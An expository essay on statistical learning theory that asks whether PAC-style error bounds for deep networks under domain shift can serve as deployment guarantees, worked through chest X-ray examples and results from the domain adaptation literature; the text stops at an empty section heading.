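# Whether PAC-style error bounds for deep networks under domain shift can serve as deployment guarantees

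## What an error bound promises, and what domain shift takes away

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a trained machine-learning model's error rate, computed from data and correct with a probability chosen in advance. Statistical learning theory has supplied such bounds since the 1970s, mostly for models used on the same kind of data they were trained on. Deep networks, which are models with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers (parameters), are frequently used on a different kind of data. For example, a network may be trained on one hospital's scans and then used on another's. This difference is called domain shift. The question is whether anyone can still compute an error bound for a deep network under domain shift that is both correct and small enough to rely on when deciding whether to deploy it.

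In a well-documented example of domain shift, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their best network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the gap, because neither set of test images was used in training. Performance was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. Both exceptions involved Indiana, whose data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too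 few to reveal a moderate drop reliably.

Part of the explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that both hospitals had the same rate, the internal and external scores were nearly equal, at 0.739 and 0.732. The problem persists. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public X-ray classifiers, both trained on other collections, on images derived from an NIH archive. Neither reached the minimum average AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand.

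Before deploying the model, a hospital in Indiana's position would like to know an upper limit on the model's error there.

### The hold-out bound

In learning theory, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input (here an image) and y is its label (here pneumonia or no pneumonia). The source domain S is the distribution of the labelled training data, and the target domain T is the distribution of the data the model is used on. For a trained model h, the source error R_S(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a random pair from S, and the target error R_T(h) is the same probability for T. A developer can observe an empirical error, which is the share of mistakes h makes on a finite sample, such as the training sample of independent draws from S, but cannot observe R_S(h) or R_T(h) themselves.

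A PAC-style bound relates a model's true error to its empirical error, the share of errors observed in a sample. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. In the general form given by Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, the two errors differ by at most some ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the sample. Only the upper limit on the true error matters for a deployment decision, because a lower error than expected is not a problem.

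The simplest example uses labelled examples that played no part in training. Suppose a developer sets aside n source examples, trains h on the rest, and then counts mistakes on the n. Write R̂_S(h) for the observed share of mistakes and Δ = R_S(h) − R̂_S(h) for the amount by which it understates the true error. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can be much larger than its mean. Applied to e^(tΔ), for any t > 0, it gives

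P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tε) · E[e^(tΔ)].

Each mistake counts as 0 or 1, and the examples are independent. For an average of n such quantities, a result called Hoeffding's lemma gives E[e^(tΔ)] ≤ e^(t²/8n), so that

P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(t²/8n − tε).

The value of t is free. The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4nε, where it equals e^(−2nε²), and the result is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε yields the hold-out bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

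R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives the formula the same way. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.012, so a network that misreads 300 of the 10,000 images has a bound of 0.042. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, states the bound with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the margin to 0.014. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million only raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.026. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose when errors are rare, and an exact binomial calculation lowers the bound for 300 mistakes to about 0.033. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should routinely report classification results with a test-set bound of this kind.

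The formula does not depend on the network, so the margin would be the same for a model with seven parameters as for the 6,963,081-parameter network that Zech and colleagues used. A tight bound for a deep network is therefore easy to get, provided that the domains are the same and labels are available. Nagarajan calls this bound as tight as any could be, and objects only that it does not explain why networks generalise. That is a fair theoretical objection, but a hospital does not need the explanation.

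The argument needs h to be fixed before the held-out examples are drawn. It fails on the training data, as Nagarajan shows, because h depends on the examples that are supposed to be random. A network that has memorised its training labels makes no mistakes on them, whatever its true error. Bounds that use training data have to account for this dependence, which makes them very loose for deep networks.

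The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the held-out sample. If many developers each collected their own 10,000 examples from S and computed the bound for the same h, at least 95% of them would get a number that R_S(h) does not exceed. Any one developer's bound is either correct or not. The chance that the model correctly reads the image of a random patient from S is 1 − R_S(h), not 95%. The bound also applies only to the average error over all patients in S, and an average of 0.03 is compatible with an error of 0.3 in a tenth of the patients and none in the others.

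### Why the number stays at home

Now suppose the model is deployed on T. The derivation used the fact that the error on each held-out example has mean R_S(h), which is true because those examples came from S. It did not involve R_T(h). With a million held-out source images, the margin would shrink to 0.0012 and the bound would be almost exactly R_S(h), but it would provide no more information about R_T(h). The δ does not cover the shift either, because it allows only for an unlucky sample from S, and a change of hospital changes the distribution itself.

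The paper *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes an X-ray classifier trained on a children's cohort in Guangzhou. Its error was 0.021 within that cohort (97.9% accuracy) and 0.205 on images from Qatar and Bangladesh (79.5% accuracy), where it caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but also flagged about 40% of the normal images. If the developers had held out 10,000 Guangzhou images and found the same 0.021 error, the hold-out bound would have been 0.033. That bound would have been correct for Guangzhou but only about a sixth of the error on the images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, observe that without any assumption about how the domains differ, performance in the new one can be arbitrarily poor.

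### Valid, tight, estimable, computable

A useful bound on R_T(h) would need four properties that are easy to confuse. It is valid if the true error does not exceed it, and tight if it is close to the true error. It is estimable if the available data determine its value up to a known margin of error, and computable in practice if a computer can finish the calculation for a real network.

A valid error bound can carry no information. For example, "the error is at most 1" is true of every model in every hospital. Error bounds of 1 or more are called vacuous. Serious mathematics can also produce vacuous bounds. In one classical family, which Nagarajan discusses, the margin grows like √(p/n) for p parameters and n training examples. For a network the size of the one Zech and colleagues trained, with the roughly 78,000 NIH images in their training set, √(p/n) is above 9 before any constants are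 included, while the quantity it is meant to limit cannot exceed 1.

The threshold of 1 is too high. With two equally common classes, coin-flipping has an error of 0.5, so a bound of 0.5 or more does not show that a model beats guessing. For a rare disease, the bound must be much lower to show that a model beats a trivial rule. In the Indiana data, 1.0% of images showed pneumonia, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" has an error of 0.01. A correct bound of 0.04 would look excellent but would not rule out a model worse than that program.

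An estimate can be close to R_S(h) without being a valid upper bound on it. When n is 10,000, the hold-out error with no margin added usually lies within about 0.01 of R_S(h), but it falls below R_S(h) in roughly half of all draws. Gorriz therefore scores bounds separately on coverage, which is the share of repetitions in which the true error lies under the bound, and on the average gap between the bound and the true error.

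Domain shift makes error bounds harder to estimate. The bound R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h) is valid and as tight as possible, but it is useless without target labels. Less trivial bounds can have the same problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated four bounds on target error for image classifiers, and the tightest contained a term that depends on target labels. They supplied the labels for the analysis, which a new hospital could not do. The other three were estimable under the assumptions of the experiment, but in their plain form all of them exceeded 1.

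A bound can be impossible to compute even when the data contain everything needed. Several published bounds include a divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference between the domains that any model in some class could detect. In principle, unlabelled images from both hospitals are enough to estimate it. However, finding the largest difference means searching over every network of a given design, which Breitholtz and Johansson judge intractable. An approximate search makes the bound computable, but if the search misses the maximum, it underestimates the divergence and the bound may no longer be valid.

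### How two hospitals can differ

Which bounds are estimable depends on what someone is willing to assume about the shift, and theorists distinguish several kinds.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Patients at Mount Sinai were on average 63 years old and those at NIH 47, so the two collections contain different proportions of chest X-rays from older patients. This difference is covariate shift if the same image would have the same chance of a pneumonia label in either place. That condition may fail if doctors also use the patient's history to make a diagnosis, because two identical images may then deserve different probabilities of pneumonia.

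Label shift is the reverse of covariate shift. The frequency of the labels changes, but the distribution of images within each label stays the same. A difference in pneumonia prevalence between 34.2% and 1.0% would be pure label shift if nothing else differed. This shift changes the probability of pneumonia given an image. If an image has features ten times as common among pneumonia patients as among others, Bayes' rule puts that probability at about 84% where the prevalence is 34.2%, and about 9% where it is 1.0%. A bound that assumes covariate shift is unsafe under label shift because it treats this probability as fixed.

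The labelling rule can also change, so that the same image would get a different label in the other domain. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than at the other two sites. Zech and colleagues attribute the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai partly to this rule and partly to sicker patients, but could not fully separate the two causes. When the labelling rule changes, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about the change, other than labelling data again.

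Overlap requires that every input that can occur in the target domain can also occur in the source domain, though the source may contain inputs that never occur in the target. Overlap can fail even within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than its inpatient wards, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. A network trained only on the ward images would have had no inverted examples, and its source error would not indicate how well it reads them. Between hospitals, the evidence that overlap fails is only suggestive. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise an image's origin was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the field of view. This accuracy means that few source images resemble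 those in the target, but it does not prove that overlap fails, since an image may be possible at both hospitals and extremely rare at one.

A change of scanner, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift, does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. It changes the inputs and may remove overlap. Whether it preserves the probability of each label given the image depends on what the new scanner captures or misses.

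From here on, the setting is unsupervised domain adaptation, which Breitholtz and Johansson study. The developer has n_S labelled examples from the source domain and n_T unlabelled examples from the target domain. Hospitals are often in this position, because they may have plenty of archived images but expert labels are expensive and slow to obtain. With enough labelled target images, a hospital could apply the hold-out bound to R_T(h) directly. The developer can detect from unlabelled images that the inputs have changed, but not, from those images alone, that errors have increased. Badea and colleagues altered a classifier's internal representation of the images without changing any of its outputs, and a statistical monitor on the representation still raised an alarm in all six trials. An upper bound on R_T(h) in this setting has to start from the source error, add or multiply by a quantity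 that accounts for the shift, and include a margin for the finite samples.

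## How a bound on target error is derived

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known bound of this kind, for classifiers with two labels. Without target labels, a hospital can count how often a model h disagrees with another model on its images, but not how often h is wrong. The proof therefore replaces errors on the target domain with disagreements, replaces those with disagreements on the source domain, and converts these back into errors there.

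### The derivation

Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of models the learning method could return. For a deep network, H contains every setting of the weights in one architecture. For two models h and h′ in H, let R_S(h, h′) be the probability that they give different labels to a random source input, and R_T(h, h′) the same probability for a random target input. Let h* be the model in H with the smallest sum of source error R_S(h) and target error R_T(h). Its sum, λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*), is the joint error. The proof uses only the existence of h*, so nobody has to find it.

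If h misreads a target image, then either h* misreads it too or the two models disagree about it. Hence

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*).

This is the triangle inequality for classification error. The disagreement on the right can exceed the source disagreement only by as much as it changes between the domains:

R_T(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h, h*) + |R_T(h, h*) − R_S(h, h*)|.

Since h* is unknown, so is the change. The proof puts in its place the largest change for any pair of models in H, which is half of the HΔH-divergence:

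½ d_HΔH(S,T) = sup over h, h′ in H of |R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|.

Here "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that none of these changes exceeds. Back in the source domain, two models can disagree about an image only if at least one of them misreads it, so R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Putting the lines together gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ.

The hold-out bound already limits the source error R_S(h). The divergence term measures how much two models' rate of disagreement can change between the hospitals, which doesn't depend on labels. The joint error λ is small if some single model in H could classify both hospitals' images accurately. If the hospitals label the same image differently, no such model exists and λ is large. Measuring λ requires target labels.

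The divergence term still refers to the true distributions, and a developer has only samples. The correction depends on the VC dimension v of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. With n_T unlabelled inputs from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

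R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√( (2v ln(2n_T) + ln(2/δ)) / n_T ) + λ,

where d̂_HΔH is the divergence between the two samples. The factor 2v allows for the fact that the regions where two models disagree can be more complicated than the models themselves. Because the inequality holds for every h at once, a developer can train h in any way and then replace R_S(h) with its hold-out bound, giving each of the two statements half of δ.

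The margin on the divergence is far larger than the margin on the source error. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments on product reviews, using linear classifiers with v = 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 9.7. They did not try to evaluate the bound, and say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers.

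### Telling the distances apart

Three similar measures appear in this literature. The H-divergence looks at one model at a time and asks how much its share of positive answers can change:

d_H(S,T) = 2 sup over h in H of |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|.

The HΔH-divergence, as above, compares rates of disagreement between two models. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised it to the discrepancy distance, in which a loss L measures how far apart two predictions are:

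disc_L(S,T) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_S[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_T[L(h(x), h′(x))]|.

If the loss L is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they match, the discrepancy distance equals ½ d_HΔH. With other losses, the distance also applies to models that predict a number.

Suppose a scan has a single feature, its brightness, with four levels. The levels have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 in the source domain, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 in the target domain. H contains the threshold rules, which label a scan positive either if its brightness is at or above some level or if it is at or below some level. The share of scans that any one rule labels positive changes by at most 0.1 between the domains. But the share on which two rules disagree can change by 0.2, because they may disagree only on level 2, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

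| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | positive answers of one rule | 0.2 |
| HΔH-divergence | disagreements between two rules | 0.4 |
| L1 distance | any set of levels whatever | 0.6 |
| Discrepancy, 0–1 loss | disagreements, without the factor 2 | 0.2 |
| Discrepancy, absolute loss | scores proportional to brightness | 0.033 |

The last row uses a different class of models, which multiply brightness (rescaled from 0 to 1) by a weight between 0 and 1. The value in that row is the difference in average brightness. The L1 distance is larger than both divergences because it includes changes that no pair of threshold rules could detect.

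Now suppose the correct label is "positive" for levels 3 and 4 in both domains, and the deployed rule predicts "positive" from level 2 upwards. Its source error is 0.2 and its target error is 0.4. The correct rule belongs to H, so λ is 0 and the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. This equals the target error, so the bound is tight in this case.

The choice between the first two measures affects whether the bound is valid. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) gave the first version of the theorem, which used d_H where the later one has ½ d_HΔH. For example, two yes/no features might always match in the source domain and never match in the target, and the class might contain just two models that each report one feature. If each feature is "yes" half the time in both domains, d_H is 0. If the second feature is also the correct label, the model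 that reports the first has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, but the version with d_H would bound its target error at 0. The proof needs the HΔH-divergence because the region where two models disagree need not be a region that any one model marks as positive.

### Why the divergence defeats deep networks

The supremum runs over all pairs of models in H, and a deep architecture contains a great many. Suppose one network in the architecture, g, separates the two hospitals perfectly, with output 1 on every target image and 0 on every source image. The architecture also contains a network that always outputs 0, because setting the final weights to zero produces one. The two networks' outputs differ on every target image and on no source image. Half the divergence is therefore 1, its maximum, and the bound is at least 1 even for a model that makes no mistakes in either hospital.

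Real hospitals come close to this. Zech and colleagues' network recognised which hospital an image came from with 99.9% accuracy. If that accuracy holds at each hospital, a class containing the network has ½ d_HΔH of at least 0.998. Much weaker recognition still makes the bound useless. A domain classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time in each domain puts the divergence term at 0.5 or higher, and 0.5 is the error rate of random guessing between two balanced classes.

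The bound is loose because it uses too little information about the individual model, so tighter algebra would not fix it. Suppose that h is perfect in both domains, and let h′ be a network that gives the same answers as h on source images and the opposite answers on target images. A class that can recognise which hospital an image came from may well contain h′, which only has to compute h's answer and flip it for target images. Both models have a source error of 0, and they share the same divergence and λ, which depend on the class rather than the individual model. But h′ has a target error of 1, so any valid bound that uses only these three quantities must be at least 1 for both models, even though h makes no errors on the target. Ordinary training is unlikely to return h′, but the formula does not account for this.

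In practice, researchers estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error is e on equal numbers of both, the estimate of d_H is 2(1 − 2e). This is correct only for the best domain classifier in H, which an approximate search can miss even when H is linear. If the trained classifier has an error of 0.3 but another in the class has an error of 0.05, the estimate is 0.8 when it should be at least 1.8. In addition, the bound uses d_HΔH, but a domain classifier from H estimates d_H, which in the usual classes is at most d_HΔH. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their estimate is a lower bound, while the theorem requires an upper bound.

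A high estimate of the divergence is more trustworthy than a low one. If a domain classifier succeeds on fresh data, that proves the divergence is large, up to a small sampling margin. But a classifier may fail only because it was badly trained, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the divergence is small.

Choosing a simpler class can reduce the divergence, but the bound then covers only models in that class. Redko and colleagues give an example in which a linear classifier cannot separate the source samples from the target samples but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the same data have a small divergence for the linear class and a much larger one for the nonlinear class. A common compromise is to fix the network's early layers and treat only the last ones as H. This can shrink the divergence, but λ then depends on whether the fixed layers have kept the information needed to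 label both domains.

### Attempts to tighten the term

Some of the looseness does come from algebra. Suppose the best model in H has an error of 0.1 in both domains, and the developer has found it. Then R_S(h) + λ is 0.1 + 0.2, three times the true error before any divergence is added. Mansour and colleagues compare h with the best source model h_S* and the best target model h_T* separately:

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T*) + R_S(h, h_S*) + disc(S,T) + R_S(h_S*, h_T*).

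In the same case, the new bound is 0.1 plus the discrepancy. Neither bound is always smaller. The new one still contains the target error of h_T* and the disagreement between h_T* and h_S*, both of which require target labels, and the discrepancy is as large as before.

A more direct remedy is to search fewer pairs. The developer knows which h the hospital will use, so only h′ has to vary. A 2019 bound by Zhang, Liu and colleagues takes this approach and replaces disagreement with a margin loss. Under this loss, a prediction counts as safe only if the winning label's score beats the others by a set amount. This extends the bound to many labels and to the scores that networks produce. The bound still includes a joint error, now measured with margins, and Redko and colleagues list it among the bounds with a term that cannot be estimated.

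Localisation restricts the search further, to models whose source error is at most some r. Wang and Mao (2024) give an example in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, the target is uniform between 0 and 2, the correct rule has its threshold at ½, and the class contains all thresholds from 0 to ½. Over the whole class, disagreement with the correct rule changes by up to 0.25 between the domains. Among rules with a source error of at most ¼, it changes by up to 0.125, and as r approaches 0 the change disappears. However, if r is too small, h* may fall outside the restricted set and the joint error grows. The joint error of the restricted class also remains unmeasured.

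Neither restriction helps when networks in the class can tell which hospital an image came from. A network h′ that agrees with h on source images and reverses its answers on target images can still be paired with a fixed h, and it passes any test of source error that h passes. Bounds based on a search for the worst plausible labelling start from the same fixed h and try to exclude networks like h′ by other means.

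The main proposal of Wang and Mao changes the kind of distance. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more likely an input is in the target than in the source. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln w(x) over target inputs, is one example. They define a version that sees the distributions only through disagreements with h. For 0–1 loss and KL, it works out as follows. Write p for R_S(h, h′) and q for R_T(h, h′), and let D be the largest value over h′ in H of

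q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Their bound is then R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2D) + λ.

In the brightness example, the worst h′ has p = 0.2 and q = 0.4. D is therefore 0.105, and the added term, √(2D), is 0.46, compared with 0.2 for the HΔH term. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at least 2(q − p)², so √(2D) is always at least twice the largest change in disagreement between h and another model. For the flipped network, p is 0 and q is 1, so D is infinite. The measure also has advantages. It matches what training algorithms optimise more closely than earlier f-divergence theory did, and with localisation, the sampling margins can shrink roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n when source errors are very small. λ remains in the bound in every case.

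Information-theoretic bounds drop the search over models altogether. In Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the basic result for 0–1 loss is

|R_T(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ √( ½ KL(T‖S) ),

where S and T are distributions of inputs and labels together. It contains no λ and no supremum, and it allows random labels and any number of classes. But this KL divergence is the sum of one part for the inputs and another for the labels given the inputs, and the second part needs target labels. A companion theorem removes that part and brings λ back.

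The input part is 0.208 in the brightness example, which adds 0.32 to the source error. It is infinite if overlap fails, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Wang and Mao also derive bounds that account for the learning algorithm, but those limit the average gap over repeated training runs, not the gap for the one network a hospital has bought.

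### The bound as a guide for algorithms

Defenders of this theory can fairly reply that its founders mostly didn't intend the numbers as guarantees. Ben-David and colleagues say that the curves they plot from the bound do not approximate the value of the true error. They wanted to know whether the bound's terms changed in the right direction. For two of their source domains, book and DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above ½.

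The 2007 paper offers some evidence that they do. Ben-David and colleagues used the *Wall Street Journal* to train a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, and then applied it to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the words. The first kept the original three million features, the second projected them at random onto 200 dimensions, and the third, structural correspondence learning, related words through features frequent in both domains.

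| Representation | Source training loss | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The first row provides no useful guarantee, because the divergence is near its maximum even though the tagger gets three words in four right. The table is more useful as design advice. The representation with a low loss and a low divergence did best, and the random projection shows that a low divergence helps little if the source loss is high. But the table covers only three representations, and the size of a drop in divergence is a poor guide to the size of the drop in error. Moving from the original features to structural correspondence cut the estimated divergence by almost nine-tenths but the target error by only about a seventh.

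The later paper used the same theory to work out how much weight to give each set of data when a developer has some labelled target reviews and many source reviews. Ben-David and colleagues chose the weight that minimised an approximate bound, and in each of their comparisons that weight also gave a low test error. For values close to those in their experiments, by their formula, the source data should be ignored entirely once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews. This figure is rough because they dropped constants and logarithms from the bound. The reasoning works even if the bound is not below 1, as long as the balance between its terms is about right.

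Later results from deep learning are stronger evidence of the same sort. Domain-adversarial training, which was directly inspired by the HΔH-divergence, trains a network to label source images using features that reveal as little as possible about which domain an image came from. On Office-31, a benchmark of 31 kinds of object photographed in three settings, Wang and Mao list an average target accuracy of 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with domain-adversarial training, 88.9% with the margin method and 90.1% with the best of their own methods.

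However, these algorithms do not minimise the bounds that inspired them. The proof in an earlier f-divergence theory by Acuna and colleagues requires an absolute value in the discrepancy, but their algorithm omits it. When Wang and Mao restored it in training, the estimated discrepancy exploded. Their own algorithm also uses a substitute loss and an approximate search for h′, so its result is not a certified upper bound.

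The defence therefore holds for algorithm design but not for deployment. A researcher who uses the bound to design an algorithm can check the result against the benchmark's target labels, which is how the accuracies above were obtained. A hospital without labels cannot tell whether the algorithm works on its own images.

A developer can use even a vacuous bound to see where effort would be wasted. As the samples grow, the margins for finite data shrink towards zero, but the divergence and λ do not change. So no amount of source data or unlabelled target images can distinguish h from the network that flips its answers.

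## Terms that cannot be measured without target labels

No bound that a developer could compute from only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs can rule out the network with reversed answers, whether or not the bound uses a divergence.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a developer trained a network on Mount Sinai's ward images, and the hospital wants to use it on the colour-inverted emergency images. Assume that no image can occur in both places, so the two distributions have disjoint supports. Now imagine two worlds, A and B, with the same ward images, ward labels and emergency images. Every emergency image that shows pneumonia in world A is normal in world B, and vice versa.

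1. Any method for computing a bound receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same number.
2. If a model h misreads a share e of the emergency images in world A, it misreads 1 − e of them in world B. With only two labels, every mistake becomes a correct answer and every correct answer a mistake.
3. A bound that is valid in both worlds is at least e and at least 1 − e, so it is at least 0.5.

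Allowing a PAC-style bound to fail with probability δ changes little. Samples have the same distribution in worlds A and B, so the bound is below the true error in A or in B for at most a fraction 2δ of samples. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 or more for at least 90% of samples.

The figure of 0.5 is the weakest form of the result. The data are consistent with a world where h is perfect on the emergency images and with the reversed world where it is always wrong, and a bound that is valid in the reversed world must be 1. If the supports partly overlap, the argument applies to the target images outside the overlap. For example, if 20% of target images could never occur in the source domain, a bound that is valid in both worlds must add at least 0.1 to the error from the other 80%.

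The covariate shift assumption does not help distinguish the two worlds, because it holds in both. It requires a single labelling rule for both domains, which constrains labels only on inputs that the domains share. No image occurs in both the ward and the emergency data, so in world A a single rule can give ward images their ward labels and emergency images their world-A labels, and in world B another rule can do the same with the world-B labels.

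A radiologist would find world B absurd, because inverting the colours of an image doesn't change whether the patient is ill. That is a good reason to ignore world B, but it depends on knowing how the images were made, and neither dataset contains that information. A bound below 0.5 has to assume something of this kind, for example that the true labelling rule is simple, and it is only as reliable as that assumption.

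### Which assumptions are enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examined three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small joint error λ. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) added assumptions about the density ratio and about what the developer already knows. The main results concern whether any learner is guaranteed to find a model with low target error.

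| Assumptions | Enough? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, with a low source error |
| Covariate shift, limited density ratio, small class with a perfect target model | Only with samples that grow with the number of possible inputs |
| Covariate shift, limited density ratio, small class with a perfect source model | Yes |

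Covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee low target error even when both hold, as an example with threshold rules on brightness shows. Suppose all source scans are either very dark and negative or very bright and positive, and all target scans have medium brightness. The medium scans are all positive in world A and all negative in world B. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, and λ is 0 in both because some threshold labels every scan correctly in each. But the source scans don't show whether the threshold belongs below or above the medium range. Any learned model's target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so for every training sample the error is at least ½ in at least one world. In one of the worlds, the error must therefore be at least ½ for at least half of the samples. The theorem in Redko and colleagues has the same form, stating that for any learner and any sample sizes,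 some labelling produces a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

Covariate shift and a small divergence can also leave λ large, for a different reason. Suppose brightness has 2,000 levels, with the source spread evenly over the even-numbered levels and the target over the odd-numbered ones. Any two threshold rules disagree on almost equal numbers of even and odd levels, so their rate of disagreement changes by at most 0.001 between the domains. No source scan has an odd level, so source labels cannot show how the odd levels are labelled. If the odd levels follow the same threshold as their neighbours, λ is 0, and if their labels are reversed, λ is about 1. The divergence is small in both cases because threshold rules cannot separate even levels from odd ones.

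The HΔH bound adds two terms to the source error, the divergence and λ. If both are small, the bound stays close to the source error, and there is no need to assume covariate shift. Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, but they need target labels to check that λ is small.

Ben-David and colleagues also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. They constructed pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task of each pair and badly damages it in the other.

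The result on density ratios is more surprising, because it starts from much stronger assumptions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. Covariate shift holds, no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source, and the developer knows a class with a VC dimension of only 1 that contains a perfect model for the target. Even so, for some such classes no learner can reach a target error of ε with probability 1 − δ if

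n_S + n_T < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below ½. Black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner would need about 3 × 10³⁸ examples.

This theorem is about learning a model, and certifying a given model is easier under the same assumptions. If no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source, then R_T(h) ≤ 2R_S(h), so any model with a low hold-out error on the source also has a low target error. But no learner can be sure of finding such a model, because a class that contains a perfect target model may contain no good source model. This problem disappears if the developer knows a small class that contains a perfect source model, since enough source data then bring the source error close to zero. Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the huge sample can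 consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are much cheaper than labels.

Another option is to assume that labels rarely change between similar inputs. Ben-David uses this assumption to give a guarantee for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest source example. With n_S source examples and d-dimensional inputs, the guarantee's sample-size term is proportional to n_S^(−1/(d+1)). For 256-pixel images, going from one source image to a million reduces that term by about 5%.

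### Giving each world a probability

All of these results concern the worst case, and one could object that world B shouldn't count as much as world A. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measure average difficulty under covariate shift instead. They suppose that the learner knows a probability distribution π over possible worlds, where each world consists of a source distribution, a target distribution and a labelling rule. The best learner uses the data to update π and gives each target input its most probable label. Its expected error is

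1 − E_T[ max over y of P(y | x, data) ].

This is 0.5, as before, if π gives worlds A and B equal probability, and 0.01 if π gives A a probability of 0.99.

Prior knowledge of this kind can make up for even a complete lack of overlap between source and target. In one of their examples, inputs lie on a circle and a straight line through its centre separates the labels. The source covers one quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best learner makes no mistakes, because a line through the centre divides opposite quarters in the same way. If the target is an adjacent quarter, the best learner's average error is 0.125. The f-divergence between source and target is infinite in both cases.

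In another example, a learner can locate the class boundary from the position of the target inputs and can tell which side is positive from a single labelled source example. The optimal error is 0 even though the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum, so a large divergence does not rule out successful adaptation.

The main difficulty is obtaining π. A hospital has no list of possible labelling rules with their probabilities, and the data cannot determine the relative probability of two worlds that fit them equally well. Also, if world B has a 1% probability, the average error can be 0.01 even though the error in world B is 1. Dong and colleagues' main proposal, a measure based on the average entropy of the predicted target labels, gives a lower bound on the error. A developer can use it to learn that every method will do badly, but not to certify that a given model does well.

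### When matched features make things worse

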